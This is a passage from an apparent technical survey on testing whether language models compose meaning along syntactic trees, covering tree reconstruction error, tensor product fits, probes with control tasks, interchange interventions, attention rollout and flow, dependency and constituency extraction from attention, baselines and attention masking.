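Vectors that hardly vary also produce a low TRE. Andreas trained 100 pairs of networks in which a "speaker" described objects to a "listener" in a code of their own. Pairs with lower TRE tended to communicate worse, largely because many of the low-error codes were trivial, such as the same message for every object. *Locality and compositionality in zero-shot learning* (2019) therefore divides the TRE by the TRE for randomly assigned attributes, so that the ratio isn't low merely because the vectors are easy to decompose in general.

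*Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?* (2022) adapts the test to language models. It takes the vectors of a phrase's two parts from the model and fits only the rule that combines them. A tester can then check the rule on phrases left out of the fitting.

### Fitting positions in a tree

McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, fitted a different formula to recurrent networks, most of which read a sequence one item at a time. Each item i has a vector fᵢ for its content and a vector rᵢ for its role, such as "left child of the right branch". The formula is

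v ≈ M · flatten(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ)

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other to make a table. "Flatten" turns the sum of these tables into one long vector, and M is a fitted matrix.

For example, the content (2, 3) with the role (1, 0) fills the first column of a table with 2 and 3, and the content (5, 1) with the role (0, 1) fills the second column with 5 and 1. Both items can still be read from the sum. Giving every item the same role would produce a "bag of words", which loses the order of the items. If both items here had the role (1, 0), only their total, (7, 4), would remain.

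McCoy and colleagues tested a fit by replacing the network's encoder with the fitted formula, leaving the decoder unchanged, and counting how often the output was still right. This is a stricter check than measuring distance, because the decoder must be able to use the approximation. The task was to reproduce sequences of up to six digits. Only roles based on tree positions gave a good fit for a network built along trees. For an ordinary left-to-right network, roles based on each digit's position from both ends gave over 99 percent accuracy.

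Four networks trained on real sentences looked much less structured. InferSent, a recurrent sentence encoder, had an error of 0.16 for tree positions and 0.19 for a bag of words, where 1 is the error for random vectors. The tree-based sentiment network of Socher and colleagues had errors of 0.17 and 0.27, respectively. This network computes along a tree by design, so it is reassuring that tree positions gave the lower error.

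However, the formula adds up all the words at once and never computes a vector for a phrase. A good fit shows that the final vector records each word's place in the tree, but the network could have computed those places without building phrases from the bottom up.

### Probing for subexpressions

Probes can test whether a network's internal state contains the intermediate results of a computation. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) did this with nested arithmetic in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. They worked out what the internal state should contain at each step under different hypotheses, then trained probes to test those predictions. If a model evaluates (2 + 3) × 4 along its tree, a probe should find the value 5 somewhere in the model's internal state after the model has read the inner sum.

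However, the probe might learn the task by itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a control task that gives each word a random label, which stays the same in every context. A probe can learn these labels only by memorizing each word's label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested ELMo, a recurrent language model, on parts of speech and on dependency links, which connect each word to the word it depends on in a grammatical tree. For the links, the control randomly chose whether each word would always link to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last.

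| Task | Probe | Real task | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Parts of speech | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tree links | Bilinear (one matrix) | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Tree links | One hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |

The probe with a hidden layer found 92.3 percent of the tree links, but it learned arbitrary links slightly better, so its accuracy isn't strong evidence for a tree. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), such low selectivity leaves the question open, because the tree may be in the vectors even though the probe can't show it.

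*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. One probe in the paper scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, even though other tests suggested that it did little learning by itself. A vector that identifies its word makes the random labels easier to learn, so part of the control score is due to the vector.

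The control also has to suit the task. Arithmetic has only ten digits, so a probe can easily memorize a label for each. A harder control would give every inner expression an arbitrary fixed value, so that (2 + 3) always counts as 8 and (1 + 6) as 3. Position can also give a probe a shortcut, because deeply nested parts tend to sit away from the ends. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) handles a similar problem by shuffling labels only among vectors at the same position. All 50 probes at the paper's main layers beat that control.

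None of these controls would catch a linear probe that does the addition itself. If a vector stores the amounts 2 and 3 separately, the probe can add them and output 5 even if the model never computed the sum. Products are safer to probe for, because a linear probe cannot multiply two separately stored amounts. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) uses prompts such as "2 + 3 * 3 =" and probes for the product, 9. Belinkov's warning that the model may not use the probed value still applies, even to a probe that passes every control.

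### Swapping a subexpression

One can test whether the model uses an internal value by changing it and observing the output. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes an interchange intervention as setting an internal quantity to the value it would have on a different input. In a neural network this is activation patching, except that the proposed tree also predicts exactly what the new output should be.

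To test whether a model follows the proposed tree for (2 + 3) × 4, we can replace the vector for its inner sum with the one from (1 + 6) × 3. If the model follows the tree, it now multiplies 7 by 4, and the output changes from 20 to 28. If the patch instead copies the donor expression's final answer, the output is 21. Using (1 + 6) × 4 as the donor would not distinguish the two cases, because both would give 28.

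| What the patch transfers | Output with donor (1 + 6) × 4 | Output with donor (1 + 6) × 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing the model uses | 20 | 20 |
| The donor's whole answer | 28 | 21 |
| Only the second digit, 6 | 32 | 32 |
| The inner sum, 7 | 28 | 28 |

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example that avoids the trap. The base is (4 + 2) + 8 = 14, the donor is (3 + 9) + 7, and the predicted output combines the donor's inner sum with the base's 8. (The paper's figure puts that inner sum at 11 and the prediction at 19. The correct values are 12 and 20.)

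A swap that gives 28 shows that everything the rest of the computation uses from the inner expression passes through the patched vector. The vector might still hold 1 and 6 separately, with a later layer adding them. This would fit the functional claim, since a recursive network may store a phrase in any form, but it would undermine the claim that the model has already done the sum. Comparing the vectors for (1 + 6) and (3 + 4) would help, because a model that keeps only the sum should produce similar vectors for both.

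A failed swap is harder to interpret. The analyst may have patched the wrong layer or token, and the model may still be reading the original 2 and 3 from their own positions. A failed swap is therefore evidence against the tree only at the layers and tokens tested.

Swaps need controls too. A donor such as (4 + 1) × 3 has the same inner sum, so it should leave the output at 20. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a donor with the same rule but different tokens, and also patches randomly chosen attention heads. The paper attributes an effect to the proposed mechanism only if it is larger than the effects of both controls.

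The tester also needs to count how often the output matches the prediction, not just how often it changes. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) swapped intermediate states in a model that handles both images and text. Thirteen answers changed, but none of the 384 swaps produced the predicted answer. The swaps came from only 16 pairs of problems, so they are weaker evidence than 384 independent swaps would be.

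### When probes and swaps disagree

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, ran both kinds of test on the same transformers. The task was to find one digit of a number N written in base B, where D says which digit, counting from 0 on the right. The answer is

⌊N / B^D⌋ mod B

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod B" means the remainder after dividing by B. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, this gives 255 / 16 = 15.94, which rounds down to 15 and leaves a remainder of 15. The formula has an obvious tree: compute B^D, divide N by it, round down, then take the remainder.

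Darade and Thorat trained three 10-layer, left-to-right transformers from different random starting points, with N up to 999 and B from 2 to 30. Accuracy averaged 99.83 percent on combinations of N and B held out from training.

Linear probes made the staged computation look plausible. At the position of the token for D, which came after N and B in the test prompts, they recovered B^D with an R² of 1.00 (1 means perfect prediction) and the quotient N / B^D with an R² of 0.96. A linear formula using N, B and D reached only 0.25 and 0.50, respectively. However, some of these quantities were almost as easy to read from the networks before any training.

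The next step was to block the output positions from attending to D's position. Blocking this in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75 percent, while blocking it in just the first two layers cut accuracy to 73.08 percent. So the output depended mostly on attention to D's position in the early layers.

To find out what information the output used from D's position, Darade and Thorat replaced the keys and values there with those from a donor prompt, but only for attention from the output positions. If the output used the quotient stored there, a donor with a different N should change the answer. For example, with B = 16 and D = 1, replacing the quotient for 255 with the one for 100 should change the answer from 15 to 6.

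| The donor differs only in | Model keeps its original answer | Model gives the donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| N | 100% | 0% |
| B | 100% | 0% |
| D | 0% | 99.84% |

The output took the value of D from that position and no information about N or B. A probe could find the quotient there, but the output didn't use it.

A search for a smaller set of attention routes supported this. Keeping about 20 percent of the candidate connections preserved 93.40 percent accuracy. In the remaining connections, N, B and D reached the output positions by mostly separate routes and came together only there. The same pattern appeared in all three networks.

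This is strong evidence against one version of the tree, in which the model computes the quotient at D's position and passes it on. It doesn't rule out the tree altogether, because Darade and Thorat did not work out how the output positions combine the three numbers. Those positions could compute B^D and the quotient in the proposed order. The route search also found a sufficient set of connections, but did not show that it is the only one.

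### Maps that are too flexible

The swaps so far replace the whole activation vector at one place in the network. But a model may spread an intermediate value over many neurons that also hold other information. Researchers therefore often learn a reversible map that converts the vector into new coordinates, swap only the coordinates assigned to the value, and convert back. They train the map so that the swaps produce the predicted outputs, and report the share of swaps that do, called interchange intervention accuracy.

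Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be any reversible function, a perfect one exists for *any* algorithm that solves the task. Their main assumptions are that the network also solves the task, has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps, gives every input a different vector in every layer, and can produce every output from some vector in each layer. Because no two inputs share a vector, the vector for (2 + 3) × 4 identifies the whole expression. A flexible enough map can decode the expression, compute the 5 itself, and turn the swapped coordinates into some vector that makes the network output 28, so the swap succeeds even if the network never computes an inner sum.

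Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other and the model must name the recipient. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate value, the order in which the names recur. With a non-linear map, the swaps reached 100 percent accuracy on untrained language models, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to that only on the fully trained model.

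Those test sentences were new, but they reused names from the sentences that had trained the map. When Sutter and colleagues tested the non-linear map on entirely different names, it failed on the untrained model but worked perfectly on the trained one. This suggests that its earlier success on the untrained model depended on memorizing names. The equivalent precaution for arithmetic is to hold out some operands, not just some expressions.

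Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They grant that a network can implement an algorithm under a very complicated map, but they deny that such a claim explains much. A good explanation should predict what the network will do with new inputs, so the analyst should restrict the map and test it on inputs not used to fit it.

This is a good reply, but nobody knows exactly how strict the restriction should be. Most researchers allow only linear maps, which can miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences in a clearly non-linear form, though they know of no such case for an intermediate value in a pretrained large language model. Linear maps may still be too permissive, since Sutter and colleagues found that they sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy on the task, which suggests that the map had learned some of the task itself.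 Running the same procedure on an untrained copy of the network gives a useful baseline.

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several different algorithms could match the same network with perfect interchange accuracy, and that one algorithm could match several different parts of it. Some of this is harmless, since *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that describing a mechanism in more or less detail already gives different interpretations. The answer can also depend on the intervention. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their values with ones from other inputs.

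A tester should test rival trees with the same procedure. For 2 + 3 + 4, one tree adds 2 and 3 first and another adds 3 and 4 first. If swapping the inner sum works equally well for both trees on held-out numbers, the swaps give no reason to prefer either tree.

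## Testing whether attention is tree-shaped

Fitting, probing and swapping test what a network computes. The topological claim is about the routes information takes through the network, so testing it requires looking at attention directly. This involves choosing how to measure attention, which heads to include and how to turn the measurements into a tree, and any of these choices can change the result.

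### What to measure

The raw attention weight is the simplest measure. It needs no extra computation and shows exactly how a head divided its average among the tokens. But a token's contribution also depends on its value vector, so Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, combine the two. For a token with vector x, they define

f(x) = (xW_V + b)W_O

This is what the head would add to the destination's residual stream if it gave that token all of its attention. W_V is the value matrix, b is a constant vector and W_O is the output matrix. The amount that token j sends to token i is the length of this vector after weighting:

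amount = ‖αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)‖

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight.

If the output matrix changed nothing, this measure would rank *delicious* second in the earlier calculation for *apples*, even though it had the smallest attention weight. In BERT, the length of f(x) within a head typically varied from 0.78 to 1.22 times its average, so this measure and the attention weights will roughly agree for many tokens. They disagree sharply for separators and punctuation, which get large weights but add little to the output. Because length ignores direction, two tokens whose vectors cancel out would both seem to contribute a lot.

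Both measures describe a single layer. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to combine layers. The first, attention rollout, averages the weights W over all the heads in a layer and mixes in the table I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. This stands for the vector that each token already has in the residual stream. Rollout then multiplies the tables from the bottom layer upwards:

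A = 0.5W + 0.5I

R(layer l) = A(layer l) × R(layer l − 1)

In the two-layer example from the start, *apples* attends to *red* and *delicious* attends to *are* in the first layer, and *delicious* attends to *apples* in the second. If the words otherwise attend only to themselves, then after the first layer *apples* is half *red* and half *apples*, while *delicious* is half *are* and half *delicious*. The second layer mixes these two equally, so *delicious* ends up with a quarter from each of the four words, even though its raw attention in that layer goes only to *apples* and itself.

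However, rollout doesn't record which routes produced the quarters. Suppose instead that *delicious* gives a third of its attention to each of the other words in both layers, while those words attend only to themselves. Its rollout row is again four quarters, even though no phrase formed. Only the row for *apples* would differ. Rollout is therefore useful for finding which words could have influenced a token, but a poor way to find the shape of the routes.

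The second method, attention flow, treats each attention weight as the capacity of a pipe and computes the maximum flow between two tokens. Each path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe allows, whereas rollout multiplies the weights along the path. In the clean case, *delicious* gets a flow of 0.5 from *red* and a rollout of 0.25.

Abnar and Zuidema tested these measures on a small six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, as in *the key to the cabinets*. They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and ranked the words by how much the prediction changed. This ranking correlated at 0.29 with the ranking by raw attention in the last layer, compared with 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Rollout and flow had almost no advantage in a larger model that classifies sentiment, where they measured importance with gradients instead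 and all three correlations were between 0.09 and 0.14.

Abnar and Zuidema also warn that in left-to-right models both methods will favour the first tokens, which every later token can see, unless the tester corrects for this. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "information flow" and "influence" to refer only to rollout's own approximation, not to what happens to the hidden vectors. The weighted length, measured layer by layer, is usually the best choice for testing the topological claim.

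### One head or many

*What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) examined each of the 144 attention heads in the smaller BERT model separately, using newspaper sentences with known dependency links from each word to its parent. A head's prediction for each word was the other word that received the most attention from it. The baseline always predicted the word at one fixed distance, such as the next word, using whichever distance worked best for each type of link.

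| Type of link | Best head (% correct) | Best fixed distance (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner to noun | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Object to verb | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Object to preposition | 76.3 | 34.6 |
| Adjective to noun | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Noun to noun, in compounds | 70.4 | 70.2 |
| All links | 34.5 | 26.3 |

Some heads specialized in particular grammatical relations. The one that linked objects to their verbs was right more than twice as often as the baseline, without being trained to do this. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) calls this specialization "Syntactic Attention Structure". But no single head came close to following the whole tree, and for compound nouns the best head did no better than always guessing the next word.

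If the tree is spread over many heads, combining them might recover it. A plain average works badly when one head tracks objects, another tracks determiners and the rest do something else, so Clark and colleagues trained a probe to weight the heads. This probe found 61 percent of the links. Letting the weights depend on the words themselves raised this to 77 percent, while the same probe on a BERT with mostly random weights reached 30 percent. A small network given only the words and the distances between them found 58 percent, so the probe that used attention alone was only three points better than a method that used no attention. The 77 percent is better evidence that attention encodes the tree, but part of that score comes from what the probe learned about words.

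*Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (2020) describes two simpler options: averaging all the heads in a layer, or using the best few heads from anywhere in the model. The second usually suits a search for syntax, but finding a tree in one head shows only that some of the routes information can take are tree-shaped. If 11 heads in a layer attend everywhere and the twelfth follows a tree, information isn't moving along a tree, because it can travel through any of the 12. Showing that the model as a whole moves information along a tree requires testing every head that matters to the output.

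### Turning weights into a tree

The standard tool for dependency links is the maximum spanning tree, the set of links with the highest total weight that connects all the words without forming a loop. In *Attention Can Reflect Syntactic Structure (If You Let It)*, Ravishankar, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) first remove the special tokens that mark the start and end of the text. Where the model has split a word into fragments, they add up the attention *to* the fragments and average the attention *from* them. Since a head may attend from parent to child or from child to parent, they multiply the weights in the two directions for each pair of words.

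Here is an invented table for *red apples are delicious*, with each row showing how one word divides its attention.

| | red | apples | are | delicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| apples | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| are | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| delicious | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

*Apples* attends to *delicious* with weight 0.40, and *delicious* attends to *apples* with weight 0.50, so their link scores 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20. The other links are scored the same way.

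| Link | Score | In the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| apples–delicious | 0.20 | Yes |
| are–delicious | 0.15 | Yes |
| apples–are | 0.09 | No, it would close a loop |
| red–apples | 0.06 | Yes |
| red–are | 0.01 | No |
| red–delicious | 0.01 | No |

Because the scores are the same in both directions, one can build the tree by going down the list and skipping any link that would close a loop. The resulting tree has a total score of 0.41 and matches the one in Universal Dependencies, a widely used annotation scheme. In that tree, *apples* and *are* both depend on *delicious*, and *red* depends on *apples*. The usual measure is the percentage of correct links found, ignoring direction, which is 100% here.

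*Syntactic Substitutability as Unsupervised Dependency Syntax* (2022) points out that this method assumes grammatically linked words attend to each other more than unlinked words do. That often fails, since a high weight may reflect two words that refer to the same thing or have similar meanings. But the assumption is stricter than necessary, since the tree in the example came out right even though *apples–are* scored higher than the correct link *red–apples*.

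As with tree projection, the algorithm always returns a tree, so getting one is not evidence that attention is tree-shaped. The perfect score above is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a random tree gets some links right by chance. A tree over n words uses n − 1 of the n(n − 1)/2 possible links. With random weights, every link is equally likely to be chosen, so the tree contains 2/n of the correct links on average, which is half of them in a four-word sentence and a tenth in a twenty-word sentence.

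Multiplying the two attention weights for each pair of words doesn't work in left-to-right models, because one of the weights is always zero. A test can use the remaining weight alone, but this makes it even easier to get a tree. If every word after the first links to the earlier word it attends to most, the links always connect the whole sentence and cannot form a loop.

Nested phrases call for chart parsing, the same kind of search that finds the tree with the lowest total SCI. Kim, Li and Lee (2020), in *Multilingual Chart-based Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models*, give each span a cost equal to the average distance between the attention rows of its words, taken over all pairs:

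own cost = average of d(row x, row y) over all pairs of words x, y in the span

total cost = own cost + lowest total cost of any way to split the span in two

Single words have a score of 0. One distance used to compare attention rows is the Hellinger distance, d(p, q) = √(1 − Σ√(pᵢqᵢ)), which is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows with no overlap.

In the table above, *apples are* scores 0.255, *are delicious* scores 0.340 and *red apples* scores 0.371. The tree with the lowest total is (red ((apples are) delicious)), whose two nodes between the root and the words score 0.255 + 0.321 = 0.576. The grammar-book tree, ((red apples) (are delicious)), totals 0.371 + 0.340 = 0.711. The same attention pattern therefore gives the correct dependency tree but the wrong phrase tree.

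A spanning tree links words that attend to each other, while chart parsing groups words that attend to the same places, because it compares the rows of the attention matrix, as *Revisiting the Practical Effectiveness of Constituency Parse Extraction from Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) explains. Kim and colleagues reason that such words will develop similar vectors in later layers. Similar attention may be a good clue to phrases, but two words can attend to the same places without ever exchanging information, so a good chart-parsing score is weak evidence that information moves between words along a tree.

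### Baselines

A tree derived from attention needs to beat trees that can be built without any knowledge of the sentence. For dependency links, the simplest such tree is a chain that connects each word to its neighbours. In the worked example, the chain contains two of the three links. Ravishankar and colleagues compared the chain with the best of the 144 heads in multilingual BERT, on the same 1,000 sentences in 18 languages.

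| Language | Chain of neighbours | Best head | Best head after training to parse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Czech | 40 | 53 | 78 |
| English | 36 | 47 | 71 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | 64 |
| French | 40 | 41 | 45 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | 38 |

The best head scored higher than the chain in every language, but by only one point in French and Chinese. That lead is negligible because the researchers picked the best of 144 heads using the same sentences they scored it on.

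The last column helps check the extraction method. Ravishankar and colleagues trained the model to produce the correct trees for these sentences, then repeated the extraction. The large gains in Czech and English show that the method can find a tree when attention contains one. But the score fell in Chinese, so a low score may also mean that the model stores the structure somewhere other than in one head's attention weights.

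For phrases, the baseline is usually the right-branching tree. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) show in *On the Branching Bias of Syntax Extracted from Pre-trained Language Models* that some extraction methods favour this tree automatically. They fed random numbers to the parsing algorithms, then repeated the test on English with the word order reversed, which makes most right-branching phrases left-branching. An unbiased method should do equally well on normal and reversed English.

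| Source of the trees | F1, English | F1, reversed English |
|---|---|---|
| Random trees | 18.3 | 18.4 |
| Random scores, parser known as MART | 26.1 | 15.4 |
| Random left-to-right attention, unbiased parser | 20.4 | 13.2 |
| Right-branching trees | 35.8 | 10.4 |
| Trained BERT, MART | 35.8 | 19.5 |

With only random numbers as input, the MART parser gained almost eight points on English. With a trained BERT, it scored the same as right-branching trees on English but 16 points lower on reversed English, even though Li and colleagues had trained a separate BERT on reversed text. It still scored higher with BERT than with random numbers in both directions, so it extracted some information from the model. Left-to-right attention is also biased, even with random weights and an unbiased parser. Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019), in *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*,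 had earlier found the same kind of bias in another popular parser, which also cannot produce some trees.

An untrained copy of the model shows how much of the result comes from the architecture. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) compared the 384 heads of the larger BERT model with untrained heads and a fixed-distance baseline. For links between verbs and their objects, the best trained head scored 86.4 percent, the best untrained head 12.9 and the best fixed distance 40.5. For adjectives, the figures were 84.0, 11.1 and 78.7. Most of the adjective score is available from position alone, so comparing trained heads only with untrained ones would overstate how much BERT has learned about adjectives.

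Htut and colleagues also extracted complete spanning trees. These trees did not score substantially better than a right-branching baseline, even though the algorithm was given the correct root of each one. Like Clark and colleagues, they found heads that tracked particular dependency relations, but no single head that tracked all of them well.

Shuffling the words helps identify heads that respond only to position. A head that always attends to the previous word produces the same chain on a scrambled sentence as on a real one. But shuffled text is unlike the training data, so a change in the tree doesn't prove that the original tree reflected grammar.

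The last precaution is to choose heads on one dataset and score them on another. Kim and colleagues selected about 20 heads using English sentences with known trees, then applied them to eight other languages. With the multilingual model XLM-R, these heads scored an F1 of 46.2 on French, slightly above the 45.5 for heads chosen on French and well above the 26.4 for right-branching trees. On Korean, they scored 48.9, below the 54.3 for heads chosen on Korean but far above the 22.2 for random trees. Scores this high in other languages show that the heads weren't just chosen by luck. They found more than half of the noun phrases in every language tested for this, but did worse on verb phrases, much as Li and Lu's distortion method did.

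### Trees built from hidden vectors

A spanning tree doesn't have to come from attention. Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues (2026), in *StructLens*, build one from the residual stream at each layer. They define the similarity of two tokens with vectors hᵢ and hⱼ as

similarity = 1 / (1 + ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖)

and link each token to the most similar token before it. As with left-to-right attention, this always produces a tree.

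They then count the connected groups of four tokens in the tree and calculate what share are unbroken runs in the text. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, this share rose from the lower to the middle layers and then fell. Shuffling the input lowered this share. In training checkpoints of a third model, OLMo2, short runs appeared before longer ones.

This is evidence about how models organize text, but it tests neither claim. Two tokens can have similar vectors without either attending to the other, so the tree doesn't show how attention routes information. Similarity between tokens in the same sentence also doesn't show whether a phrase's vector depends on its context. The score doesn't measure hierarchy, because a plain chain in which each token links to the one before it gets a perfect score.

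### Heads that follow two links at once

*Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) extends the study of heads to GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, and also tests whether heads follow paths of two or three links. In *The teacher placed a book of science on the shelf*, the dependency tree links *placed* to *shelf*, and *shelf* to *on*. A head that attends directly from *on* to *placed* skips *shelf*, the word between them in the tree.

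They scored every head on an English treebank by how often its strongest attention joined the two ends of a link or path. They then repeated the scoring without pairs of adjacent words, which are common. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the best head joined.

| Model | Pairs counted | *placed–on* (two links) | *placed–shelf* (one link) | *book–of* (two links) | *book–science* (one link) |
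|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | All | 71.1 | 40.5 | 76.4 | 42.3 |
| GPT-2 XL | Not adjacent | 56.6 | 40.7 | 37.3 | 42.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | All | 69.5 | 31.1 | 82.9 | 45.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | Not adjacent | 48.8 | 31.4 | 41.5 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 62.6 | 26.6 | 78.8 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Not adjacent | 56.3 | 26.2 | 44.0 | 32.0 |

Sashida and colleagues conclude that the main patterns remain when adjacent pairs are excluded, but this is true for only some types of pair. For *placed–on*, the two-link path keeps its advantage in all three models. For *book–of*, the advantage reverses in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3. Only 1,022 of the 6,883 pairs of this type remained, so most of the original score came from words attending to their neighbours. The advantage also reverses in all three models for the path from a coordinated word to its *and*.

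The study goes further than the 2019 work by interfering with the heads. For each selected head, the researchers kept the weight on the first token, which attracts a lot of attention in these models whatever the sentence, and spread the rest evenly over the other available tokens. They then measured accuracy on BLiMP, where the model must prefer the grammatical sentence in a pair, and LAMBADA, where it must predict the last word of a passage from its wider context. These are the drops for GPT-2 XL, in percentage points:

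| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% for *placed–shelf* links | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Best 10% for *placed–on* paths | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All of these drops were larger than those from flattening the same number of random heads. Most other types of path showed a similar pattern, but for loosely attached clauses the effects were close to those of flattening random heads. On LAMBADA, the gap between selected and random heads in Llama 3 was smaller.

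So these heads affect the models' performance, which scores based on attention alone could not establish. It is less certain that they do so because they follow syntax. The biggest losses were on predicting a word from its wider context, not on grammar, which suggests that the heads also do more general work. Random heads are a weak control, and a better one would be heads that attend over similar distances but don't match the dependency paths.

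### Deleting attention outside the tree

Flattening whole heads also doesn't test whether attention is tree-shaped, because it removes attention both along the tree and outside it. A stricter test keeps the links in the proposed tree, deletes all the others, and measures how much worse the model performs.

*Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes a suitable mask, although as a way to build syntax into a model. Let ω(i, j) be the number of links between words i and j in the tree. Before the softmax, the mask sets

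score(i, j) = −∞ if ω(i, j) > ω_max

With ω_max = 1, each word can attend only to itself, its parent and its children. In the worked example, *apples* is two links from *are*, so its attention weight of 0.30 on *are* drops to zero. The softmax rescales the remaining weights, and the row for *apples* changes from (0.20, 0.10, 0.30, 0.40) to (0.29, 0.14, 0, 0.57). *Red* can still influence *delicious*, but only through *apples*, which takes two layers.

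The mask should apply to every head in every layer, because otherwise information can bypass the tree through the unmasked heads. It should still allow attention to separators and the first token, since blocking that could damage the model for reasons unrelated to the tree. If the loss is large, a tester can then mask a few layers at a time to see where it arises.

Any such deletion disturbs the model, so the result needs controls. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks attention between particular kinds of token in every head, either in windows of four layers or throughout the model, and compares this with blocking other kinds of attention in the same layers. The natural control for a sentence's tree is the tree of another sentence of the same length. Every tree over n words has n − 1 links, so with ω_max = 1 both trees delete the same number of pairs. A chain linking each word to its neighbours also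 deletes that many, and it is a stricter control. If the model does as well with the chain, the result can't be attributed to the grammar's tree.

A drop in performance is more convincing evidence when it is specific to what was removed. *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations* (2024) masked the heads that seemed to look up one type of dependency link. For many of the types tested, accuracy fell on transformations involving that link, while masking random heads or the heads for other links had very little effect. The equivalent here is to reverse the test by deleting the links in the tree and keeping the rest. If the tree carries the information, this should reduce performance much more than deleting the same number of pairs outside the tree.

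If deleting the attention outside the tree causes only a small loss, while doing the same with the wrong trees causes a large one, that would be strong evidence that the tree's routes are sufficient. If the loss is small for every tree, the task probably doesn't depend much on attention between words. That is a real possibility even for syntax. When *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* removed components one at a time, the feed-forward parts accounted for 65 percent of the total effect on syntactic transformations and attention for 35 percent.

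A large drop in performance is harder to interpret. The model may need routes outside the tree, or it may perform badly only because it wasn't trained with the mask. Loosening the mask one link at a time can help distinguish these explanations. If performance recovers at ω_max = 2 for the correct tree but not for the wrong ones, the model's attention follows the tree loosely, with some heads skipping a word as they do in the path from *on* to *placed*.

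## The four combinations, and whether one of them is impossible

A model can pass or fail the functional and topological tests separately, which gives four possible results. Murty and colleagues sort transformers this way in an appendix, using *red apples are delicious* as the input.

| | Attention forms a tree | Attention doesn't form a tree |
|---|---|---|
| A recursive network fits well | Both | Function only |
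| No recursive network fits well | Attention only | Neither |

They draw an example for three of the four cells and leave "attention only" empty. They state that a transformer with tree-shaped attention must also be close to a recursive network, but give no argument for this. If they are right, showing that attention is tree-shaped also establishes the functional claim, with no need to test the phrase vectors. Whether they are right depends on how strictly one defines tree-shaped attention.

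### A toy model for each of the other cells

Three invented two-layer models illustrate the other cells. Each word starts with a vector of length 1, at right angles to the other words' vectors. Each layer updates a word's vector by adding what the word receives through attention, and there is no feed-forward part. Attention weights depend only on position, so replacing a word doesn't change them.

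A word with nothing to collect attends to a start marker whose value vector is zero. Large models do something similar. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost 80 percent of the attention in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B goes to the start marker. The paper also describes a head in Gemma 7B where the start marker had the smallest value vector, so attending to it changed very little.

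It also matters where in the network each phrase's vector comes from. Here, a word's vector comes from the input, a two-word phrase's vector is the sum of its words' vectors after layer 1, and the sentence's vector is the one at *delicious* after layer 2.

| | Both | Function only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | *apples* attends to *red*; *delicious* attends to *are* | Head A: every word attends equally to all four. Head B: every word attends equally to the two words of the other phrase | Every word attends equally to all four |
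| Layer 2 | *delicious* attends to *apples* | Every word attends equally to all four | Every word attends equally to all four |
| *red apples* depends on | *red*, *apples* | *red*, *apples* | All four words |
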